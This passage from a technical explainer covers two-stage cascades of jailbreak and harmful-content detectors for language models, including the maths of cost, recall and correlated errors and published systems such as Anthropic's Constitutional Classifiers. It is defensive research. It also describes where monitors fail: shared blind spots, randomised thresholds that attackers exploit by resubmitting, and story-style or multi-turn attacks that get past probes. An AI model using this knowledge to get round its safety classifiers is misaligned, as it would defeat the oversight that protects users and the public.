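With detector A at a threshold of 0.2, the escalation rate e is 0.001 × 0.98 + 0.999 × 0.10, or 10.1%. If one run of A takes 1 unit of compute and one run of B takes 100, the cascade takes 1 + 0.101 × 100 = 11.1 units per prompt, compared with 100 for running B on everything. Of the 100,880 prompts that A escalates in a day, 980 are harmful. When attacks are this rare, the escalation rate is nearly equal to the first stage's false-positive rate, as Viola and Jones noted for face detection.

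A cascade is cheaper than the second stage alone when the escalation rate e is below 1 − c₁/c₂, as dividing the cost formula by c₂ shows. For detectors A and B, that means any escalation rate below 99%. *CT0* (2026), which describes a small language model for security work, checks this relation against measured running times. The model has a fast mode, which reads the input once and returns a score, and a slow mode, which writes out an answer. On most tasks the measured cost was close to the prediction.

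Two tasks didn't fit. In one, the fast mode escalated 52% of cases, but the cascade cost only a fifth as much as the slow mode because it rewrote just the uncertain parts of each answer. In the other, the cascade ran a slow selection step before escalating everything, so it was slower than the slow mode alone. The formula is accurate only if c₂ is the average cost of the inputs that the first stage escalates. If a jailbreak filter mostly escalates long conversations, c₂ will be higher than the average cost for all traffic.

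The formula also shows which stage is worth making cheaper. In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built from two language models, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The formula gives the first stage 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.10) = 77% of the total cost, which matches the share they report. Making that stage cheaper could therefore save them much more than escalating less. For detectors A and B, escalating less could save more, because B accounts for 91% of the cost.

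An average across all prompts can hide long delays for some users. If B takes two seconds and the service waits for its result, 99,900 benign prompts a day are delayed by two seconds, while the other 899,100 go through without waiting for B.

### Recall and false alarms when both stages must flag

When both stages must flag an input, the cascade's recall is the share of harmful inputs that get a flag from each stage, and its false-positive rate is the same share for benign inputs:

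recall = R₁ × R₂′

false-positive rate = F₁ × F₂′

Here R₂′ and F₂′ are the second stage's rates on only the inputs that reach it. *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* gives the same products for any number of stages. If each of ten stages keeps 99% of the faces and 30% of the non-face windows that reach it, the cascade finds 90% of faces and falsely accepts about six in a million non-face windows.

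These formulas always hold, but an operator who has tested B separately knows its rates on all inputs (R₂ and F₂), not on the inputs A escalates. These rates are the same if the stages' errors are independent given the true label. This means that among harmful prompts, and separately among benign ones, B is equally likely to flag a prompt whether or not A flagged it. A and B will still agree on most prompts, because both are usually right.

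If A and B make independent errors, the cascade of the two has a recall of 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1% and a false-positive rate of 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.01%. The table compares it with each detector alone. The last row shows a cascade with an escalation band, which sends inputs to B if A scores them between 0.2 and 0.95 and blocks them if A scores them higher. This row assumes that B's error rates are the same within the band as elsewhere.

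| System | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms | Precision | Cost per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, threshold 0.2 | 980 | 99,900 | 1.0% | 1 |
| B alone | 950 | 999 | 48.7% | 100 |
| A then B, both must flag | 931 | 100 | 90.3% | 11.1 |
| A then B, escalation band | 951 | 300 | 76.0% | 11.0 |

Requiring both A and B to flag a prompt removes nine tenths of B's false alarms and raises precision from 49% to 90%. In the odds formula, their ratios of recall to false-positive rate multiply. A's ratio of 9.8 and B's of 950 give the cascade a ratio of 9,310, well above the 999 benign prompts for every harmful one.

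*Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same calculation for tools that judge whether an automated attack on a model has succeeded. It assumes that 5% of attacks succeed and that a simple pattern-matching scorer catches 90% of the successes with a false-positive rate of 30%, which gives a precision of 14%. Adding an independent judge with 85% recall and a 10% false-positive rate raises precision to 57% but lowers recall from 90% to 76.5%.

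The loss of recall is smaller for A and B, but it may still matter more than the gain in precision. The cascade misses 19 more attacks a day than B alone and raises 899 fewer false alarms, or about 47 fewer for each extra miss. If a miss is as bad as 200 false alarms, B alone does less total harm through its errors, and the reason to use the cascade is its lower cost. The operator could also lower B's threshold to recover some recall, since the cascade raises fewer false alarms than B alone, so it makes sense to set both thresholds together.

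### The ceiling on recall

The second stage can't catch an attack that never reaches it. With A at a threshold of 0.2, 20 of the 1,000 harmful prompts score too low to reach B, so the cascade's recall can't exceed 98% even if B is perfect. With A at 0.8, the limit would be 70%. This is why Viola and Jones judged a first filter mainly by how many faces it wrongly rejected.

If the service blocks an input only when both stages flag it, B also limits recall, because any jailbreak that B misses gets through. Recall therefore can't exceed the lower of the two stages' recalls, which is 95% here.

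With an escalation band, overall recall is no longer limited to B's. In the example, 400 harmful prompts score above 0.95, and the service blocks all of them without running B, which would have missed about 20. The band's recall is 95.1%, slightly higher than B's. But the false-positive rate can't fall below 0.02%, A's rate at the upper threshold. The band catches 20 more attacks than the cascade that requires both flags and raises 200 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is at least ten times as bad as a false alarm. Skipping B above 0.95 saves hardly any computation, because only 600 prompts a day score that high.

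Averaging can also raise recall above B's, because a high score from A can make up for a score from B that falls just short of its threshold. But A still limits recall in all three layouts, because a harmful prompt that scores below the escalation threshold gets through. The only ways to catch it within the cascade are to lower that threshold or improve A.

### When a second check makes decisions worse

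Using an escalation band can give a lower error rate than using either classifier alone. Kramár and colleagues combined their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

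Sending more prompts to Flash eventually raised the error again, likely in part because Flash does worse than the probe on some prompts. For example, it flagged 14.1% of short benign security questions, compared with 6.7% for the probe. Once the band covers the scores where the probe is often wrong, widening it further replaces some of the probe's good decisions with worse ones from Flash.

In a more extreme case from *CT0*, a cascade of a fast and a slow mode was 82.3% accurate, compared with 96.5% for the fast mode alone. The task was to tell whether 600 replies were refusals. Almost all the fast mode's mistakes had scores between 0.3 and 0.7, and it was right on 99.6% of the replies outside that range, which made up 85% of the total. An escalation band would suit such a classifier if the second stage were more accurate, but the slow mode was much worse at the task and missed 48.9% of refusals.

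The same model's results on WildJailbreak show how the placement of a band can cause errors. The test used 300 harmful and 210 benign prompts:

| Mode | Harmful prompts caught | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fast mode, threshold 0.3 | 264 | 13 |
| Slow mode | 289 | 30 |
| Cascade | 279 | 32 |

The cascade did worse than the slow mode on both measures. It sent prompts scoring from 0.3 to 0.7 to the slow mode, but used a blocking threshold of 0.2 outside that range. It therefore blocked prompts scoring between 0.2 and 0.3 without a second check, even though more suspicious prompts got one. On the same benign prompts, the fast mode's false-positive rate was 16.2% at a threshold of 0.2 and 6.7% at 0.3, so about 20 of the cascade's 32 false alarms probably came from prompts scoring between the two thresholds. The slow mode would have cleared some of these if the 0.3 cutoff for a second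 check had been lowered to 0.2.

### If the errors are not independent

A and B rarely make errors independently. Most classifiers give a high score to a benign question about how a piece of malware spread, so a prompt that causes a false alarm in A is more likely than average to cause one in B. In Viola and Jones's face detector, the image windows that got through the first stage were harder than typical windows, and later stages had higher false-positive rates on them.

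Even without independence, the two detectors' separate error rates limit what a cascade that requires both flags can do. Of the 1,000 harmful prompts, A misses 20 and B would miss 50. If no prompt is in both groups, the cascade misses 70 and has a recall of 93%. If all 20 of A's misses are among B's 50, it misses only 50 and has a recall of 95%. In general,

R₁ + R₂ − 1 ≤ recall ≤ the smaller of R₁ and R₂

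where the lower bound is zero if the sum on the left is negative. The same reasoning gives the limits for false alarms. B alone would flag 999 benign prompts, and the cascade blocks only those that A flags too. That could be none of them or all of them, so the false-positive rate is between 0 and 0.1%.

Dependence between the two detectors' misses can thus change recall by at most two percentage points here. Shared misses raise recall, because an attack that both detectors miss counts only once. The range is narrow because A misses few attacks. With two detectors that each catch 60% of attacks, recall could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

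Precision depends much more on the share of B's false alarms that A also flags. In the table, this share varies while recall stays at 93.1%.

| Share of B's false alarms that A also flags | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 10% (independent errors) | 100 | 90% |
| 25% | 250 | 79% |
| 50% | 500 | 65% |
| 100% | 999 | 48% |

In the worst case, the cascade is about as precise as B alone, but it still costs a ninth as much because the escalation rate depends only on A. An operator who mainly wants to save money can accept a lot of overlap, but one who needs 90% precision has to check the overlap first. The simplest check is to run the whole cascade on a large sample of benign prompts and count the false alarms, instead of multiplying the separate rates.

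Noumi and colleagues go further and argue that a cascade gains nothing over its first stage if the second stage repeats all of the first stage's mistakes. This can't happen with the error rates in their example. A judge that repeated every false alarm of a scorer with a false-positive rate of 30% would itself have a false-positive rate of at least 30%, not 10%. If the judge's rate is 10%, the cascade's precision is at least 28%, twice that of the scorer alone. Their warning applies to a second stage that nobody has tested separately.

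### Why related models share errors

Two classifiers fine-tuned from the same language model start with the same representation of text. If the original model handles a language poorly or can't decode a cipher, both classifiers will probably have the same weakness. Developers also tend to train both on the same examples, so if every question about pathogens is labeled harmful, both will wrongly flag biology students' questions. A small classifier trained to reproduce a larger one's verdicts will also copy some of its mistakes.

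*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. For two closely related Llama models, the figure was 97%. Models from the same company made more similar errors. On a second leaderboard, where architecture information was available, models with the same architecture did too.

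Buying the second stage from another company may not be enough to keep the two stages from making similar errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors even after accounting for company and architecture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes/no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning and architectures as causes.

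Neither result measures how much two jailbreak classifiers' errors overlap. Two classifiers that both give a wrong yes/no verdict on an input necessarily give the same one, so the relevant measure for a cascade is how often both are wrong on the same input. Part of the correlation between forecasters' errors also comes from the outcomes themselves, because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

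Noumi and colleagues recommend a second stage that comes from a different provider, uses different evidence or applies a fixed rule. A probe and a language model use different evidence, and McKenzie and colleagues found that adding a language model to a probe improved detection even when the language model alone performed worse than the probe. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from a probe and an external classifier were less correlated than scores from two external classifiers.

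A less accurate second stage can therefore produce a more precise cascade. Suppose A also flags 60% of B's false alarms because the two come from the same model. The cascade then raises about 600 false alarms a day. Replacing B with an unrelated classifier that has three times B's false-positive rate would reduce that to about 300 if A flagged only 10% of the new classifier's false alarms.

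## Setting the thresholds of both stages together

Detector A's threshold determines which prompts reach detector B, so B's best threshold depends on A's. Adding B also changes A's best threshold, since A's false alarms then lead to a second check instead of a refusal. An operator who tunes each detector separately can end up with a much worse system than one who tunes the same two detectors together.

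### Why the best thresholds change

In the example traffic, 0.1% of prompts are harmful. The harmful share of the prompts that A passes to B is A's precision, which is 1.0% with A's threshold at 0.2, 4.3% at 0.5 and 25.9% at 0.8.

When harmful prompts are more common, loosening a classifier adds fewer false alarms for each extra attack it catches. Suppose loosening B raises its recall from 95% to 98% and its false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. If B runs on every prompt, loosening it catches 30 more attacks a day and adds about 4,000 false alarms, or 133 per extra catch. If B runs behind A at 0.2 and their errors are independent, loosening it catches 29 more attacks a day and adds 400 false alarms, or 14 per extra catch. An operator who considers a miss as bad as 50 false alarms should therefore keep B's original setting if it runs alone, but loosen it if it runs behind A.

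Separate tuning also sets A's threshold too high. If a miss is as bad as 200 false alarms, A's best threshold on its own is 0.5, and B does better on its own with the looser setting. Together, these settings would miss 118 attacks a day and raise 100 false alarms, for a weighted total of about 23,700. Lowering A's threshold to 0.2 would cut the misses to 40 and raise the false alarms to 500, for a total of about 8,400. Computation would rise from 3.1 to 11.1 units per prompt.

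### Loosening B behind A

With A at 0.2 and the looser B, each detector misses 20 of the 1,000 attacks. The cascade misses at most 40, even if the two detectors miss entirely different attacks, so its recall is at least 96%. That is higher than the 95% recall of the original B alone, and the cascade uses a ninth of the compute.

The number of false alarms is much less certain. If A and B make independent errors, the cascade has a false-positive rate of 0.05% and raises 500 false alarms a day, about half as many as the original B alone. But the looser B would flag 4,995 benign prompts a day if it ran on every prompt. If A flags all of those too, the cascade's false-positive rate is 0.5%, and its precision falls from 66% to 16%.

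The cascade raises more false alarms than the original B alone if A flags more than a fifth of the benign prompts that the looser B flags. A flags a tenth of all benign prompts, so this happens if its rate on the prompts B flags is more than twice its overall rate. That is quite plausible because classifiers tend to flag the same benign prompts, so the operator has to measure the combined rate.

The table shows both settings of B behind A at three thresholds. The recall and false alarms assume independent errors.

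| A's threshold | B's setting | Recall | False alarms a day | Cost per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Original | 93.1% | 100 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | Original | 85.5% | 20 | 3.1 |
| 0.8 | Original | 66.5% | 2 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | Looser | 96.0% | 500 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | Looser | 88.2% | 100 | 3.1 |
| 0.8 | Looser | 68.6% | 10 | 1.3 |

With the original B, raising A's threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 saves 8 units of computation per prompt and misses 76 more attacks a day. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 saves only 1.8 more units and misses another 190 attacks, so it makes sense only if computation is very scarce. Two of the pairs raise 100 false alarms a day. Of these, A at 0.2 with the original B catches 49 more attacks than A at 0.5 with the looser B, but uses 3.6 times as much computation.

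### A joint sweep

An operator can find the best pair of thresholds by trying many of them on stored scores:

1. Run both detectors on a calibration set of labelled attacks and hand-checked benign prompts, and store the scores. B has to score some prompts that A would normally allow, because otherwise the operator can't tell what a lower threshold for A would gain. B can skip prompts that score below the lowest threshold the operator would consider for A. With 100,000 benign prompts and a lowest threshold of 0.2, B scores about 10,000 of them. The whole run then costs about a tenth of what the cascade in the table's first row costs in a day.

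2. Choose perhaps 50 candidate thresholds for each detector, which gives 2,500 pairs. For each pair, count the attacks and the benign prompts that both detectors flag, and the prompts that A escalates. This takes no further model runs. Combine the rates for harmful and benign prompts using the live base rate.

3. Discard every pair that another option dominates, meaning that the other option is at least as good on recall, false alarms and cost, and better on at least one. None of the six pairs in the table dominates another. But A at 0.2 with the looser B dominates the original B alone if their errors are independent.

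4. Choose among the remaining pairs by whichever limit is hardest to meet. If the service needs a recall of 95%, only A at 0.2 with the looser B qualifies. If it can afford 5 units per prompt, A's threshold has to be at least 0.5. If reviewers can handle 50 false alarms a day, the best choice is A at 0.5 with the original B. If no more than 1% of benign users may wait for B, A's threshold has to be 0.8.

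5. Measure the chosen pair on fresh data. The pair that looks best out of 2,500 probably owes some of its result to luck, especially when the false alarms are few. A pair with a true false-positive rate of 0.05% should raise five false alarms on 10,000 benign prompts, but it will raise two or fewer about one time in eight.

With an escalation band, the sweep has a third threshold but is otherwise the same.

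### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues had no second-stage threshold to tune, because Gemini 2.5 Flash returns only a verdict. They set the lower and upper limits of the range of probe scores sent to Flash, and judged each range by its cost and by the weighted error they had used to choose the probe's own threshold.

Letting the two ends vary separately allows many more bands than a symmetric band does, but the researchers found an efficient way to search them. Start by sending every prompt to Flash. Then rank the prompts by probe score and let the probe decide some at each end, allowing the lowest-scoring prompts and blocking the highest-scoring ones. Allowing the k lowest-scoring prompts without running Flash changes the total error by

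L(k) = Σ (error if allowed − error of Flash's verdict)

where the sum runs over those k prompts. A matching function R(k) gives the change from blocking the k highest-scoring prompts. Flash's verdict on a prompt doesn't depend on the thresholds, so the two changes simply add up. The search can therefore keep choosing whichever end adds less error per Flash call saved. A change can even be negative, because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong.

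The search treats the tradeoff at each end as a smooth curve, although real thresholds give only separate points. An operator can reach the points in between by choosing at random between two policies for each prompt. For example, a service that can use 7.1 units per prompt could keep B at its looser threshold and toss a coin to set A's threshold at 0.2 or 0.5. It would catch about 921 attacks a day and raise 300 false alarms, halfway between the two rows in the table.

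Random mixing is risky against attackers, who can resubmit a prompt until they get the weaker policy. A prompt that A scores at 0.4 would skip B half the time, so two attempts would give it at least a 75% chance of getting through. Kramár and colleagues point out this danger and show that the band with the lowest error never needs mixing, because an average of two policies can't have a lower error than the better of the two.

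Used alone, the selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64% and Flash had 2.04%. When the cascade beat Flash at a fiftieth of the cost, it probably sent fewer than 8% of prompts to Flash. Sending 8% should cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, unless those prompts are unusually short. The cascade's error was lowest when it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, but the paper's appendix gives about 3% for the same point, so the exact share is unclear.

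The gain depends on which prompts go to Flash. If the researchers had sent a random 8%, the expected error would have been 0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04% = 2.59%, hardly better than the probe alone. Choosing prompts by the band did better because the probe's mistakes were concentrated among its intermediate scores.

As more prompts go to the second stage, the error has to rise again eventually in any cascade that beats its second stage, because sending everything there gives the second stage's own error. The probe and Flash are good at different things:

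| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short benign security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Very long attacks missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

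A wide band therefore tends to do worse on known jailbreaks and security questions, and a narrow one on stories and multi-turn attacks.

The error bars on these results are wide. The probe's error bars show how much its result would vary if the researchers trained another 100 copies and picked the best, while Flash's show the uncertainty from a limited test set. The cascade's error bars combine the two and come mostly from the probe. They are probably too narrow because they leave out the test-set uncertainty in the probe's own results. Sweeping the thresholds on test data may also have made the lowest point slightly optimistic.

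Flash was a better second stage than the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level, even though the cost estimate left out the text that Pro generates while reasoning. Pro flagged fewer benign security questions but missed 16.0% of short attacks. An operator should therefore include the choice of second-stage model in the sweep.

### Learning which inputs to escalate

An escalation band selects inputs with uncertain first-stage scores, but the second stage improves the verdict only when the first stage is wrong and the second is right. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained a small neural network, called a router, to predict those cases directly.

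Their first stage was the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, and their main second stage was the 8-billion-parameter version. They ran both on labelled examples from WildGuardMix and marked those only the larger guard got right. There were few of these, so they had another language model write seven paraphrases of every example. The router uses the small guard's internal representation of the input, which the small guard computes anyway, so the router adds little computation.

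On the WildGuardMix test set, the small guard had an F1 of 0.67 and the large one 0.71. A perfect router, which would use the large guard only where it corrects the small one, would reach an F1 of 0.81 and send 5.1% of cases to the large guard. It would beat the large guard alone because it would keep the small guard's verdict where only the small guard is right. No real router can do this reliably, since that would require having the correct answers in advance.

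Lee and colleagues compared their router with a rule that escalates an input when the entropy of the small guard's prediction is above 0.5 bits, which is equivalent to an escalation band from 0.11 to 0.89. They scored each method on how well it picked out the cases that only the large guard got right. Averaged over six test sets, the router's F1 was 0.50 and the band's was 0.35. The band did better on one set, OpenAI's moderation data, where its F1 was 0.42 and the router's was 0.35.

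Applying temperature scaling to the small guard's scores made the band much worse, with an average F1 of 0.17. Scaling probably moved many more scores into the band, whose limits stayed the same. The researchers didn't tune these limits, so setting them in a joint sweep might close some of the gap with the router.

A router can escalate an attack that the small guard classifies as harmless with high confidence, which a band can't do. Recall can therefore exceed the limit that a first-stage threshold sets. But Lee and colleagues warn that the router may make poor decisions if its training examples don't resemble live traffic. The router also gets no direct information from the large guard. Adding the large guard's internal representation made the router more accurate, but the system then ran slower than the large guard alone.

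The training labels also give a missed attack and a false alarm the same weight. When attacks are rare, nearly all of the first stage's errors are false alarms, so a router trained this way could end up using the second stage mostly to clear benign prompts. An operator who considers misses much worse would need to give them more weight in training.

### Joint thresholds with a statistical guarantee

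*CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) corrects for the luck in picking the best of many threshold pairs. Its system filters documents, for example to find reviews that mention a billing problem. A small language model first reads a short extract and answers if its confidence reaches a threshold λ₁. Otherwise it reads the whole document and answers if its confidence reaches a second threshold, λ₂. GPT-5.5 decides the remaining cases.

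The method looks for the pair of thresholds that makes the cascade cheapest to run while keeping its disagreement with GPT-5.5 to at most 10% of documents. It allows a 5% chance of choosing a pair that exceeds this limit. It estimates the disagreement from a random sample of documents that GPT-5.5 has labelled.

For a fixed λ₁, raising λ₂ sends more documents to GPT-5.5, so it can only reduce the disagreement. The method starts with the highest λ₂, tests lower ones in order and stops at the first that fails. To accept a bad pair, it would have to wrongly pass the first bad pair in the sequence, so one allowance for error covers the whole sequence. With 32 values of λ₁, each test can have an error probability of 5% / 32, or 0.16%. Splitting the 5% among all 2,048 pairs would leave only 0.002% for each, and fewer good pairs would pass.

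The same shortcut doesn't work for λ₁. Raising λ₁ sends more documents to the small model's second reading, which may replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

On 13 filtering tasks, the joint search averaged 93.8% accuracy. Tuning the stages separately gave 90.6% and cost 2.65 times as much. This comparison directly supports joint tuning, but He and colleagues say that the separate-tuning procedure still needs checking and that nobody has audited the cost totals.

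The guarantee also needs checking. The researchers repeated the calibration 20 times for each task, and on one task the chosen thresholds broke the 10% limit in six of the 20 runs. If the chance of a violation were 5%, six or more violations would occur in about one of every 3,000 sets of 20 runs. The researchers say they need the logs of individual runs to resolve this. Until they do, the proof supports the method better than the experiment does.

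He and colleagues limit only the overall rate of disagreement and promise nothing about recall or precision, so a jailbreak filter would need a different guarantee. In the example traffic, a filter that allowed every prompt would agree with detector B 99.8% of the time and catch no attacks. A useful guarantee would have to limit missed attacks and false alarms separately, using a sample of attacks and a sample of harmless prompts.

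The guarantee also assumes a fixed collection of documents and a random sample from it. For a continuous stream, the paper recommends recalibrating for each period. Even then, the guarantee would not cover attacks invented after the sample is taken.

### Combining guards that can each block

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 19 attacks and 15 defences to find combinations that work well together. Any guard in their system can block a request on its own, so an attack has to get past all of them. Despite its name, the system isn't a cascade in which a stage that uses little compute chooses the inputs for one that uses more.

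Blocking every prompt that either classifier flags raises recall but also adds false alarms. If the service did this with A at 0.95 and the original B, and their errors were independent, it would catch 970 attacks a day and raise about 1,200 false alarms. It would also need to run B on almost every prompt, which would take about 100 times as much compute as running A alone. A at 0.2 with the looser B catches 960 attacks with a ninth of that compute.

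Luo and Han recommend three combinations for different priorities. The table gives the reduction in attack success on two older models, the change in answer quality on ordinary requests, and the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the service rejected with GPT-5.4-mini.

| Priority | Defences | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added delay | Harmless prompts rejected |
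|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard on the prompt, a safety reminder added to it, and Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner on the reply | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 s | 7.6% |
| Answer quality | Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard on the prompt, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on the reply | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 s | 8.0% |
| Low memory use | Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard on the prompt | 86.7% | −9.6% | None | 1.2% |

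The low-memory combination did worst on ordinary requests but rejected by far the fewest suspicious-looking harmless prompts. An operator could therefore rank the combinations differently depending on which harmless prompts the test includes.

The guards also seem to miss some of the same attacks. Prompt Guard 2 alone reduced attack success by 54.0% and WildGuard alone by 79.9%. If their misses were independent, the pair should reduce it by about 91%, but the measured reduction was 86.7%. For Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on replies, the same calculation gives 90%, but the measured reduction was 83.7%. This is only a rough check, because the figures are averages over five attacks and an attack counts as successful if any of several attempts works.

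Luo and Han shortlisted the defences at each stage before they tested combinations across stages. They acknowledge that this method is certain to find the best combination only if the stages are independent. Otherwise, the shortlist could exclude two defences that look mediocre alone but work well together. They leave joint optimisation to future work. They also chose the attacks by how well they worked against models without these defences, so the results may overstate the protection against attackers who design prompts to get past the defences.

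## Cascades built by Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested two-stage cascades on commercial language models and published figures for them. Anthropic's first stage scores each exchange for harm, while OpenAI's first stage only checks whether the exchange is about a risky subject, such as biology.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

In 2025 Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, which check prompts and replies for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after their "constitution", a set of plain-language rules that allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic trained the classifiers on synthetic examples generated from these rules.

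An early prototype resisted attackers well but refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use. The next version was much less strict. According to Anthropic, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, added 23.7% to compute costs and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. On the example traffic, that would mean about 3,800 more wrongful refusals a day. Anthropic also offered prizes for breaking the system, and attackers found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most questions about a subject.

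### The four systems of January 2026

Cunningham and colleagues published the successor in January 2026, along with three systems that led up to it. The "separate classifiers" check prompts and replies independently, as in 2025. The "exchange classifier" checks the reply together with the prompt. The "two-model cascade" runs a small exchange classifier on everything and a larger one on whatever the small one flags. The final system, the "probe cascade", replaces the small classifier with a probe.

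| System | Compute (separate classifiers = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-model cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe cascade | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Red-team queries come from people Anthropic invited to attack the system. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to at least six of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

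The separate classifiers in the table are a new implementation of the 2025 design, and they refused only 0.073% of traffic. Anthropic announced that the final system's refusal rate is 87% lower than the original's (0.05% versus 0.38%). It is 32% lower than the new implementation's.

Anthropic also says the final system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. Anthropic built the system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model, so the percentage for Sonnet is probably higher.

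### A small model before a larger one

In the two-model cascade, the larger classifier is a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the smaller one costs about a third as much to run. Cunningham and colleagues set the larger classifier's threshold to meet a false-positive budget, so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations if it ran alone. For the smaller one, they used something closer to a minimum recall, with a threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming.

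These rules are easy to apply, but they don't involve searching for the best pair of thresholds. A joint sweep might have found a pair with the same recall and fewer escalations.

No attack in the prize programme got detailed answers to all eight questions from this cascade. Expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, but only with substantial effort and automated tools. The vulnerability rate in the table therefore describes only what one group of attackers found under one set of rules.

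### A probe before a larger model

The probe in the final system reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe can't block anything without the second stage, unlike the probe in the Gemini cascade, which blocks the highest-scoring prompts directly.

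The probe uses activations from every layer of the model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would still need about 21,000 times less arithmetic per token than a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

Anthropic compared an earlier probe, built on Claude Sonnet 4, with the two classifiers from the two-model cascade. The test used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had not gone into the training data. With all three thresholds set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, attacks succeeded against the probe about 1.4% of the time. That rate was lower than the small classifier's and almost as low as the Haiku classifier's. Probes that read fewer layers did worse.

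The probe also flagged more benign scientific requests than the other classifiers. All three had the same false-positive budget on WildChat, but few WildChat users are chemists asking about their work. Users of Claude Fable 5 complained about the same problem.

### Scoring a reply while the model writes it

The exchange classifiers and the probe score the reply as the model generates it, and the service stops the reply as soon as one score crosses the threshold. This can stop a harmful answer partway through, but each additional score is another chance of a false alarm, as with the MultiMax probe on long prompts.

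Smoothing reduces this risk. During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's raw scores over the latest 16 tokens:

smoothed score at token t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

where z_t is the raw score at token t. Suppose the threshold is zero and ordinary tokens score −4. A single odd token with a score of 20 would cause a false alarm without smoothing. With smoothing, the average only rises to (15 × (−4) + 20) / 16 = −2.5, and the reply continues.

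However, averaging delays detection. If the reply turns harmful and its tokens start to score 3, the average crosses zero only at the tenth harmful token. A longer window would delay detection further and could miss a short harmful passage. In the researchers' tests, a window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or much longer windows let more attacks through.

The deployed probe instead uses an exponential moving average, in which each new average is a weighted mix of the previous average and the latest score. This requires storing only one number between tokens rather than the last 16 scores. The smoothing differs slightly from the kind the researchers used to train the probe.

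Training a probe to score partial replies is also difficult because each training label applies to a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange can begin harmlessly. Suppose two exchanges have the same harmless beginning and only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout that beginning.

To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues weighted the error at each token by how harmful the probe currently judged it:

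weight at token t = exp(smoothed score at t) / sum of exp(smoothed score) over all tokens

A token with a smoothed score of 3 gets about 1,100 times the weight of one with a score of −4, so the harmless beginning of a harmful exchange hardly affects training. In a harmless exchange, the highest-scoring tokens get most of the weight, so training reduces the peaks that would cause false alarms. Smoothing and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and using both lowered it most.

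### Why a probe helps a text classifier

Cunningham and colleagues also tested pairs of classifiers by averaging their scores. Together, the probe and the Haiku classifier let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. Adding the small text classifier to the Haiku classifier gave only a modest improvement, even though the small classifier takes much more compute to run than the probe.

The likely reason is that the probe and the Haiku classifier make different mistakes. Their scores are less correlated than those of the two text classifiers, as measured by Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two classifiers order the same exchanges. All three classifiers learned from similar training data, so the difference probably arises because only the probe reads the protected model's activations.

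A rank correlation covers all the scores, including those far from any threshold, so it measures shared errors only indirectly. The better results from averaging are more direct evidence. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test data, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so choosing them that way probably added little bias.

However, the choice of attacks may have favoured the probe. The red-teamers were probably trying to get past text classifiers, judging by the systems Anthropic had tested before, so their successful attacks would tend to fool text classifiers in general. Attackers who targeted the probe might find attacks that fool both it and the Haiku classifier.

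The correlation also comes only from jailbreak attempts, so it doesn't measure how often both classifiers flag the same benign exchanges. These shared false alarms can greatly affect a cascade's precision.

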